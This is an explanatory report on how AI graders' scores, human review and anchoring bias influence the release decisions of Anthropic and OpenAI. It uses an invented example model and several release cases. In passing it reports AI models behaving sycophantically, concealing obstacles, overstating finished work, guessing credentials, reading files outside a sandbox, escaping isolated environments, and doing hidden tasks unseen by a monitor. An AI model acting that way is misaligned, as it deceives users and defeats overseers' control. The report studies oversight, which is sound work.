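# How automated evaluation scores influence decisions to release AI models, and whether human review corrects their bias

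## Automated scores, human reviewers and the release decision

Before a company releases a new AI model, it runs the model through many test sessions and examines how the model behaved. Other AI models do much of this review because the sessions are too many and too long for people to read in full. People then decide whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. Their judgement may correct errors in the automated review, but this depends on how much the automated results had already shaped what they saw and what they expected to find.

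A grader, or judge model, is an AI model or program that scores another model's outputs. The automated score it gives may be a number or a pass/fail mark, for one session or averaged over many. Graders are now common. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI models' capabilities, and lists scale and consistency as their advantages. Developers also use graders to judge conduct, such as whether a model lies or flatters.

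### From test session to approval

In an invented example, a developer has trained a model called Larch and wants to know how readily it deceives its users. Staff write 200 scenarios in which deception would be convenient, such as one where Larch has damaged a customer's spreadsheet and the customer asks whether everything went well. Because a model's output varies between runs, they run each scenario five times, for a total of 1,000 sessions. Each session produces a transcript, which is a complete record of every message and every use of a software tool.

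A grader then scores each transcript from 1 (no deception) to 10 (severe deception) and justifies the score in a few lines. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, works in much the same way. An auditor model plays the user and improvises the setting for the target model being tested, and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, states in its *Inspect Petri* documentation that a full run covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, and that the judge has 38 built-in dimensions to score, which makes more than 6,000 scores per run.

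It is hard to base a decision on 6,000 separate numbers, so developers condense them. Larch's 1,000 scores average 2.1, which passes the developer's rule that the average must stay below 2.5. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes similar rules, which require either that the combined scores reach a threshold or that every grader return a pass. A transcript-analysis tool from NIST, the US standards institute, asks several AI models to rate their confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, then averages the ratings and applies a cut-off, which was 5 in one set of reported results.

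An employee now writes a two-page summary for Larch, with the average score, the passing result, a comparison with the previous model and a few excerpts. The summary goes to three reviewers, who have two days. (A reviewer is anyone who judges the model or its transcripts after the grader has, and is a person unless the text says otherwise.) They read 40 transcripts, find the grader a little lenient, and estimate Larch's average at about 2.4, which is still under the limit. An executive then signs the approval, which records agreement that the release may go ahead but not what the executive read or in what order.

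### Bias, random error and influence

If the same grader scores the same transcript twice, it may return a 2 and then a 3. Such errors fall in both directions and largely cancel in an average. If the typical error on one of Larch's transcripts is 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the average over 1,000 transcripts will typically be off by about 1.5/√1000, or 0.05 points. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since five runs of one scenario have much in common. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) collected 185,271 valid scores from AI graders on only 20 texts, so they based their error margins on the 20 texts rather than on the individual scores.

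Grader bias is a systematic error in one direction, and averaging over more transcripts does not remove it. Suppose that patient expert readers who had not seen the grader's output would have given Larch's 1,000 transcripts an average of 2.8. The grader's bias would then be −0.7 points, and it would stay about the same after a million transcripts. Bias can also run against a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected the answer 96.12. The score rose to 95% after staff fixed such faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, so grading faults explain only part of the difference.

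Bias in this sense is an error in scoring the transcript. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even if a grader then scored every transcript correctly, the average would overstate how well the model behaves outside the test. This is a fault in the test, and people who read the same transcripts carefully might miss it too.

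An automated score's influence is separate from its accuracy. Influence is how much a decision would change if the score were different and the model were the same. Suppose the grader correctly gives Larch a 2.8, and the developer delays a release that it would have approved at 2.1. That score is accurate and has a lot of influence. If the grader is badly biased and gives Larch a 2.1, the score can still have no influence, because the developer may never open the file and may decide from its own staff's reading of the transcripts.

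Even when a score influences a release decision, its bias may not change the outcome. If the limit were 3.5 instead of 2.5, Larch would pass with a score of either 2.1 or 2.8. The number of decisions a bias changes depends on how many cases lie near the limit, so a smaller average bias can change more of them. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight AI models grade fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance, and in one condition added a fictitious earlier score below 4. Gemma-2-9B lowered its scores by only 0.07 points on average, yet its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its scores by 0.27 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 4.4 percentage points.

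A developer can therefore know its grader's bias quite precisely without knowing whether that bias affected a release. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check the grader for bias and to validate its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is a sound way to find the −0.7 bias, but it doesn't show how heavily the people who approved Larch relied on the score of 2.1.

### Three routes from the score to human judgement

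An early score can affect a later judgement if reviewers see it, if it determines what they review, or if it sets the default decision. A developer may prevent one of these effects but not the others.

Exposure means that the reviewer sees the automated score before choosing her own. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, clicking a session in the Petri log viewer opens the transcript and the judge's scoring side by side. Suppose one of Larch's reviewers opens the transcript in which the model assured the customer that the spreadsheet was fine. She sees the judge's score of 3, thinks it is too lenient and writes down 4, but she would have written 6 if she had not seen a score.

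With selection, the developer uses the scores to choose which transcripts people read. Anthropic describes this in its announcement of Petri, where judge models score every conversation and "surface the most concerning transcripts for human review". This is a sensible use of scarce reading time, but reviewers can correct the grader's mistakes only in the transcripts they receive. Suppose that Larch's reviewers received the 40 transcripts with the highest scores, and that the grader is poor at noticing deception that arranges true statements so as to mislead. The transcripts containing that deception have scores of 1 and 2, so the reviewers never see them. Selection can also happen within a single transcript. Petri's judge picks out highlights, which Meridian Labs intends to be full enough for a reader to follow the session without opening the transcript.

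Hiding the score from reviewers prevents it from influencing their judgments, but does not undo its effect on which cases they review. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a human check of three AI graders in which the annotator saw neither the grader's verdict nor the name of the model under test. For each grader, the researchers had nonetheless chosen four cases it had marked positive, three negative and three borderline. Because they knew how they had sampled each group, they could correct for this selection by weighting the results back to the full set of sessions, though with only ten cases per grader, the estimates would be very uncertain. Larch's reviewers could not do the same, because 960 of the transcripts had no chance of being selected for review.

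Suppose Larch has passed and has a launch date. Release is now the default, meaning that it will happen unless somebody objects, and a reviewer who feels uneasy must explain why the pass is wrong. If the same transcripts had received a fail, the advocates of release would have had to explain why the fail was wrong. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, before an update that made its GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.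 OpenAI says it launched because users responded favourably, so the case illustrates how good numbers in general set a default, but does not isolate the effect of a grader's score.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a number seen first, is one of two psychological tendencies that can carry a score's error into a reviewer's conclusion. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, although the wheel's number had no bearing on the answer. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

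Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of decision software in hiring, quotes the usual definition, by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. They may follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the machine did not report it (an error of omission).

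Anchoring therefore requires a number, but the number need not come from a machine. The wheel of fortune anchored people's estimates even though nobody thought its result had anything to do with the United Nations. Automation bias requires a machine but can occur without a number. In the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the decision support in their prescribing software failed to raise an alert than in a control condition without decision support. They saw no figure that could have anchored them, but they expected the software to alert them to errors.

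Anchoring and automation bias often occur together. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a detector that labels an essay "AI content: 87%", which is both a first number to anchor on and a verdict with technical authority. Some researchers count anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, their study of pathologists. For release decisions it is better to treat the two separately, because their remedies differ. Blind review, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the automated score, removes the anchor. It helps less when a reviewer skims anything without a warning flag because they assume the grader would have caught any serious problem.

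Moving towards a score is not always a mistake. A decent grader's score contains real information, unlike the wheel's number, and Rosbach and colleagues observe that it would generally be rational to move about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice. But a reviewer who cannot tell that selection has biased a score may give it exactly the weight it seems to deserve and still absorb the bias.

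### What an approval leaves open

For any particular release, the question is then whether the decision would have been the same if the automated score had been unbiased. Answering it for Larch means keeping the model, transcripts, reviewers and deadline fixed, and replacing the grader's scores with unbiased ones everywhere they were used. Reviewers would have seen the unbiased scores on their screens, the ranking that chose the 40 transcripts would have used them, and Larch would have failed with a 2.8 instead of passing. The same people might then have withheld Larch, released it to fewer users, or approved it as before.

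Suppose the reviewers would have settled on 2.8 and delayed the release. In that case, the grader's bias changed the decision, even though the reviewers had moved the figure in the right direction, from 2.1 to 2.4. Of the original 0.7-point error, 0.4 points remained after review. This remainder, the transmitted bias, was enough to keep Larch under the limit of 2.5. The weight on the score is the share of the difference between the two possible scores that appeared in the reviewers' own judgement, here a little over half.

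Suppose instead that the reviewers drew their 40 transcripts at random, read them before opening the summary, and would have reported 2.4 and approved the release whatever the grader had found. The automated score would then have had no influence. Yet the file on Larch could look the same in both cases, with a score of 2.1, a reviewers' estimate of 2.4 and a signature. The reviewers' disagreement with the grader therefore does not show whether the score influenced their estimate or the decision.

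The file doesn't show what people would have decided under a different score, so someone has to collect that evidence separately. Rosbach and colleagues did this by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same images twice, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts abandoned initially correct assessments after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. The final estimates alone would have shown that some answers were wrong, but not why. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for search-result labels, between those that people produce from scratch and those that they produce by checking a model's labels. For Larch, the equivalent would be a second group of reviewers who work without seeing the grader's scores, its ranking of the transcripts or its pass verdict.

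## What developers' documents say about the use of scores

Larch's developer used a simple rule that an average below 2.5 passed. The largest real developers' published procedures contain few rules like this. They mostly define a dangerous capability in words, describe the relevant evidence and name the people who decide whether a model has the capability. Those people also decide how much weight to give an automated score.

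### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic once came closer to a fixed rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes how the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A test result could therefore have stopped a release, provided that staff could interpret it. Interpreting results had become difficult by February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold for models that automate AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy, mainly on the grounds that a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful competitors.

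Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still contains capability thresholds, including one for models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. But Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It recommends its most demanding safeguards to the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. One threshold is numerical, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help and judging whether AI plausibly caused the difference.

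The policy is more specific about who reviews and makes decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Colleagues, and usually outside experts, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic needs approval from these two bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. Otherwise it only has to inform them, although the trust can request a review by outsiders.

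Models come out more often than risk reports, so each release comes with a system card, a long document that describes the model's tests and safeguards and explains whether the model changes the latest risk assessment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, these updates to the assessment generally go through the same internal steps as a full report. Anthropic's policy sets only minimum requirements, and the company withheld that model from general release although the policy did not require it to.

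At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a score can prompt a closer examination, but people decide the outcome. Anthropic notes that the other two companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets indicator levels for automated evaluations. A model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold, and slower work such as expert testing can confirm or reject this. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, sets alert thresholds for early-warning evaluations, and a model that reaches one triggers a response plan. If the model has reached what the company calls a critical capability level, the company cannot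 release it generally until a governance body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

### How Anthropic audits a model's behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes in detail the scores available for a release decision. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is for vetted users.

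The broadest test of the model's conduct is an automated behavioural audit, similar in design to Petri. Staff start with about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. An investigator model plays the role of Petri's auditor, and can supply tools or rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the tools are real and run on an isolated computer. The investigators were Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards. Both ran the conversational scenarios, bringing the total to about 4,100 sessions for each model compared. Mythos 5 also judged the transcripts, scoring them on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery.

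The judge scores almost every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The average for a dimension therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. A comparison removes any bias that is the same for every model, so if the judge scored all of them 0.7 points too low, the differences would still be right. But a judge may favour particular models, including itself, and Mythos 5 was one of the models it was comparing.

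When a developer judges a model against other models, the standard also changes with the models used for comparison. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 for misaligned behaviour overall, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic calls this a slight regression. It had no fixed limit like Larch's 2.5 to compare the average with, and it released the model.

The alignment assessment, which includes the audit, generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts reviewed hundreds of them by hand, which could mean anything from about 0.1% to almost 10% of the total, and other models helped to review the rest. Anthropic says the hand-read transcripts were sampled by a variety of means, which leaves open how many were chosen at random and whether the readers had already seen the judge's scores.

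Reading several hundred transcripts can be enough to estimate the judge's average bias. If the judge's errors varied as much as those of Larch's grader, readers of 300 random transcripts would typically misjudge that bias by only about 0.09 points. Rare failures are much harder to check, because if a serious one occurred in one of every 1,000 transcripts, the same readers would have only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

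The card contains evidence that human review helps. During Mythos 5.1's training, a manual review found that some computer tasks were rewarding destructive actions. A few showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which encouraged it to guess one. Anthropic then built a separate test of this behaviour and found that all its production models tried to guess credentials in every run. However, people inside the company did not catch everything. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment set up for the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its own evaluations had missed this. It also lists possible blind spots in the audit, including very long sessions, work alongside other AI models and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the sandbox.

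### Scores that staff set aside

The audit concerns how a model tends to behave. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic often does state in advance what score would be notable, but a notable score does not settle whether the model has crossed a threshold in the policy.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | The model may be able to help people make known biological weapons |
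| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 | As above |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 pathogens | Grading too unreliable to say much |
| RNA sequence design | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded | An early sign, insufficient by itself |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Range linked to a higher risk tier | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 | Inconclusive |

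The DNA test measures whether a model can design fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. An automatic grader applies five criteria to each design. Anthropic warns that this grading may exclude some valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. Its staff therefore doubted that differences between models' scores meant much in practice, and they plan to drop the test. Because the grader's errors can make scores too low or too high, staff could not simply add or subtract a correction. Setting the score aside also carried little risk, because Anthropic already treated the model as able to help with known weapons and applied the corresponding safeguards.

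The test of influence campaigns mattered more. In it, a version of the model with reduced safety training runs a campaign of voter suppression or political polarisation against simulated users. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5, and fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached that tier, because the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish levels of ability, and because persuading a simulated user may be quite different from persuading a person. Both reasons are sound, but the result gives no reassurance either, since a model well above the threshold would be expected to score near the maximum, as would one just below it. The versions with full safety training refused to take part in the campaigns, which limits the practical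 danger.

Human judgement also outweighed high test scores in Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the first notable mark on RNA design, and it beat a specialised protein model at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic calls such evaluations necessary but not sufficient, and it gave considerable weight to the judgement of experts who had tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The biologists' median rating of that help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The experts found that the model offered few new ideas and that its plans were too optimistic. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but extended its biological safeguards anyway. It is slightly less confident in this conclusion because the experts had mostly used an earlier version without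 the usual safeguards, which it suspects was somewhat weaker in these respects than the released one.

Staff can also trust a score for one purpose and doubt it for another. CoBench, an internal test, gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work and suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test. They still cited the result as evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace Anthropic's researchers, because they expected a model that could to score at least 85%. It is reasonable to rely on a test for large differences but not small ones, but an outsider will find this judgement hard to assess because staff decided which differences to trust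 after seeing the result.

### Judgement and its critics

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has reviewed many of these cards, argues that the final risk determinations are "a function of vibes". In his account of the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up moderately, and then decides informally whether they have gone up enough. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he agrees with most of those in the 5.2 card, but he objects that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have led to a different decision.

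Mowshowitz disputes outright Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, which the policy sets at a doubled rate of progress. He reports that the card's estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy's wording covers both. Anthropic had also changed its interpretation of the trend. In September, it took a recent rise in its capability index to be a one-time jump, but by November it considered a lasting change of slope the better description.

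He is also concerned that the argument in each card covers only the changes since the last assessment, so small changes could add up without anyone re-examining the original argument. In the 5.1 card, for example, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it on LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use at the time. Anthropic judged that the newer model was not significantly better at undermining oversight and did not change its argument. That may well be right for a single change, but a few more changes of this size would make a large difference.

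The case for relying on judgement is strongest where tests no longer distinguish between models. Recent Claude models had exceeded the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company no longer ran them for Mythos 5.1. A rule tied to those tasks would have produced the same result for every new model. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using Mythos 5.1 in their daily work, where it stated guesses as facts, overstated how much it had finished and ignored important instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found it strongest on tasks with clear measures of success and plentiful feedback. Such tasks are the easiest to score automatically, so scores could make a model look closer to replacing researchers than it is.

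Judgement can also make an assessment more cautious. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it believed its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The weakness of relying on judgement is that the people who judge when a test has stopped being informative work for the company that wants to release the model, and they already know the test's result.

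### A gate that applies a rule

A developer can avoid that problem by fixing the rule before running the test. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes an arrangement of this kind for a chatbot that answered questions about marketing data. It was an application built on an existing model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the stakes were much lower than in the release of a new frontier model. Whenever programmers merged a change into the main version, software put a bank of test questions to the chatbot and calculated five measures:

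- at least 80% of the tests completed without a problem;
- context preserved in at least 90% of research conversations with several turns;
- 95% of responses delivered within 15 seconds;
- at least 95% of the safety tests passed;
- sources cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed them.

If the new version met all five targets, the gate promoted it. If any measure fell below 70% of its target (56% for citations, for example), the gate rolled the version back. Otherwise, the gate put the version on hold, and engineers had to review it. In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 versions and rolled back two, both because they cited sources in only 50% of the relevant answers. It never put a version on hold, so the rule never required human judgement.

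Maiorano then tested how far people agreed with the gate's checks. Two evaluators read 40 responses that had passed and 20 that had failed, without seeing the automated verdicts. The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa with the gate was 0.17 for the first evaluator and 0.00 for the second. The study's percentages of agreement imply that the first evaluator accepted 34 of the 40 responses that had passed and 14 of the 20 that had failed, and that the second accepted 36 and 18, or 90% of each group.

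Most of the disagreement between the automated checks and the human evaluators arose because the checks failed responses for faults that are not visible in the text. Of the 20 failures, 16 were responses that had taken too long, and the other four involved errors in routing or in extracting the measures. The evaluators also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.36. The automated checks missed some faults of content too. An AI judge in the same study rejected nine of the 40 responses they had passed, because these were cut off, invented product features or had other such faults. Low agreement does not show whether the checks or the evaluators are biased, since people who read transcripts and a program that checks speed and citations can each be right about different things.

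### What the people who decided had seen

A score's influence is easy to calculate when the rule is fixed. Maiorano removed one measure at a time and reapplied the rule to the same 38 runs. The gate would have promoted both versions it had rolled back if the citation measure were removed, but removing the safety measure would have changed no decisions.

Nobody can rerun a system card in this way. Anthropic says its staff's own use of the model was the evidence that mattered most in its decision on automated research. But this is the decision-makers' account of their reasons, and people are often unaware of what has influenced them. Staff who had heard that a new model scored about as well as the last one might also have viewed its mistakes differently from staff who hadn't.

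Outside assessment does not separate the two influences either. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's conclusion, but METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a small number of tests itself, over ten working days. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider a risk report under Anthropic's policy, they receive the specialists' conclusions together with the feedback on them. The procedure does not require them to record a view first.

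## Release decisions in which scores and human judgement can be compared

Developers rarely publish their staff's opinions of a model alongside its scores, but in three cases enough is public to compare the scores, the opinions and the release decision. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite some of its testers' doubts, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 amid a dispute over what its figures meant.

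### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

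OpenAI checked new versions in four ways. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the model. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks".

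The offline evaluations and A/B tests had good results, and the only contrary evidence was some testers' sense that the model was slightly off. A few worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI began the launch on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

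OpenAI gives users' positive signals as its reason for launching. Those signals were numbers, but they came from people. Judging from OpenAI's account, the offline evaluations seem to have had a smaller part in the decision, mainly by giving no reason to stop. None of the evaluations used for deployment specifically tracked sycophancy, so their good results were not errors in measuring it. It was as if Larch's grader had correctly scored 1,000 transcripts for rudeness and the developer had taken the low average as a sign that the model was honest.

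The A/B tests had a different fault, which was that they relied partly on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update. If users tend to reward agreement, as OpenAI says they sometimes do, a more flattering model would do better in both training and testing, and a larger trial would not have corrected the bias. The testers' impressions did not depend on those ratings, which is probably why they noticed something the other measures missed. But "slightly off" could also describe a harmless change in style, so it gave the people deciding on the release very little to act on. OpenAI does not say whether the testers already knew the other results. If they did, they might have been more hesitant to object.

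On 2 May OpenAI said that launching the April update had been the wrong decision and promised to change its process. It would add evaluations of sycophancy and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

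There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. In 2025 it used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to stop launches. By September 2026, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a new model had to pass an alignment evaluation before even internal use. Later that month OpenAI withheld Astra's successor because of faults in its behaviour. This is better evidence than the overview, since a company can list such a requirement without ever blocking a model. OpenAI's promise to stop a launch over testers' impressions, even when the scores are good, is harder to verify.

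### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had dropped the plan, the company confirmed this in a statement from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done. It was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also exceed limits the user set.

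Press accounts that draw on the *Journal*'s report give more detail. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done.

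Jain's statement does not make clear whether automated scores, human testing or both led to the decision. OpenAI found more deception than in the previous model, which suggests that it measured both models in the same way, and it already had tests it could use for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and heeds warnings, and on whether it deceives users about coding work or a broken search tool. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, which were far too many for staff to read closely. It had concluded from its evaluations that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within scope. If OpenAI repeated these tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, as seems likely, automated graders probably supplied much of the evidence against it.

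People may still have noticed the problem first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, which could mean they saw it in their own sessions with the model or in the results of automated tests. Most plausibly, both contributed. If so, the case does not test the promise of 2025, because the researchers' judgement agreed with the scores.

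A score alone would not have been enough either, because somebody had to decide that the improvement in persistence did not make up for the lapses in staying within scope. Jain gave no numerical threshold, and recent events may have affected how strict OpenAI was. Over the summer, two models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few days before the announcement, OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites. The same scores might have been acceptable a year earlier, when overstepping a user's instructions seemed a smaller problem.

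OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI cancelled the earlier release to establish stronger safeguards. However, OpenAI reports in the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception".

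That fault resembles one of the two that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have judged that better behaviour in other areas outweighed it. An outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to tell. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so even a clear improvement in its scores would be hard to interpret.

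### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the doubling of progress

In the OpenAI cases, good scores favoured release. With Claude Mythos 5.2, the concern was that scores were rising too fast, at a rate approaching the doubled pace of progress that Anthropic uses as its threshold for automated AI research.

People had disputed Anthropic's judgements on this threshold for months. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model's card gave staff's daily experience of the model as the most significant reason for this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because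 people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In August, Anthropic revised the threshold itself (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was less certain in its overall judgement, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

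A faster rise in the index does not by itself show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. This distinction affects the threshold because if AI were responsible for a hypothetical 60% of the extra progress, it alone would have raised the rate by a factor of only about 1.5 (1 + 0.6 × 0.9).

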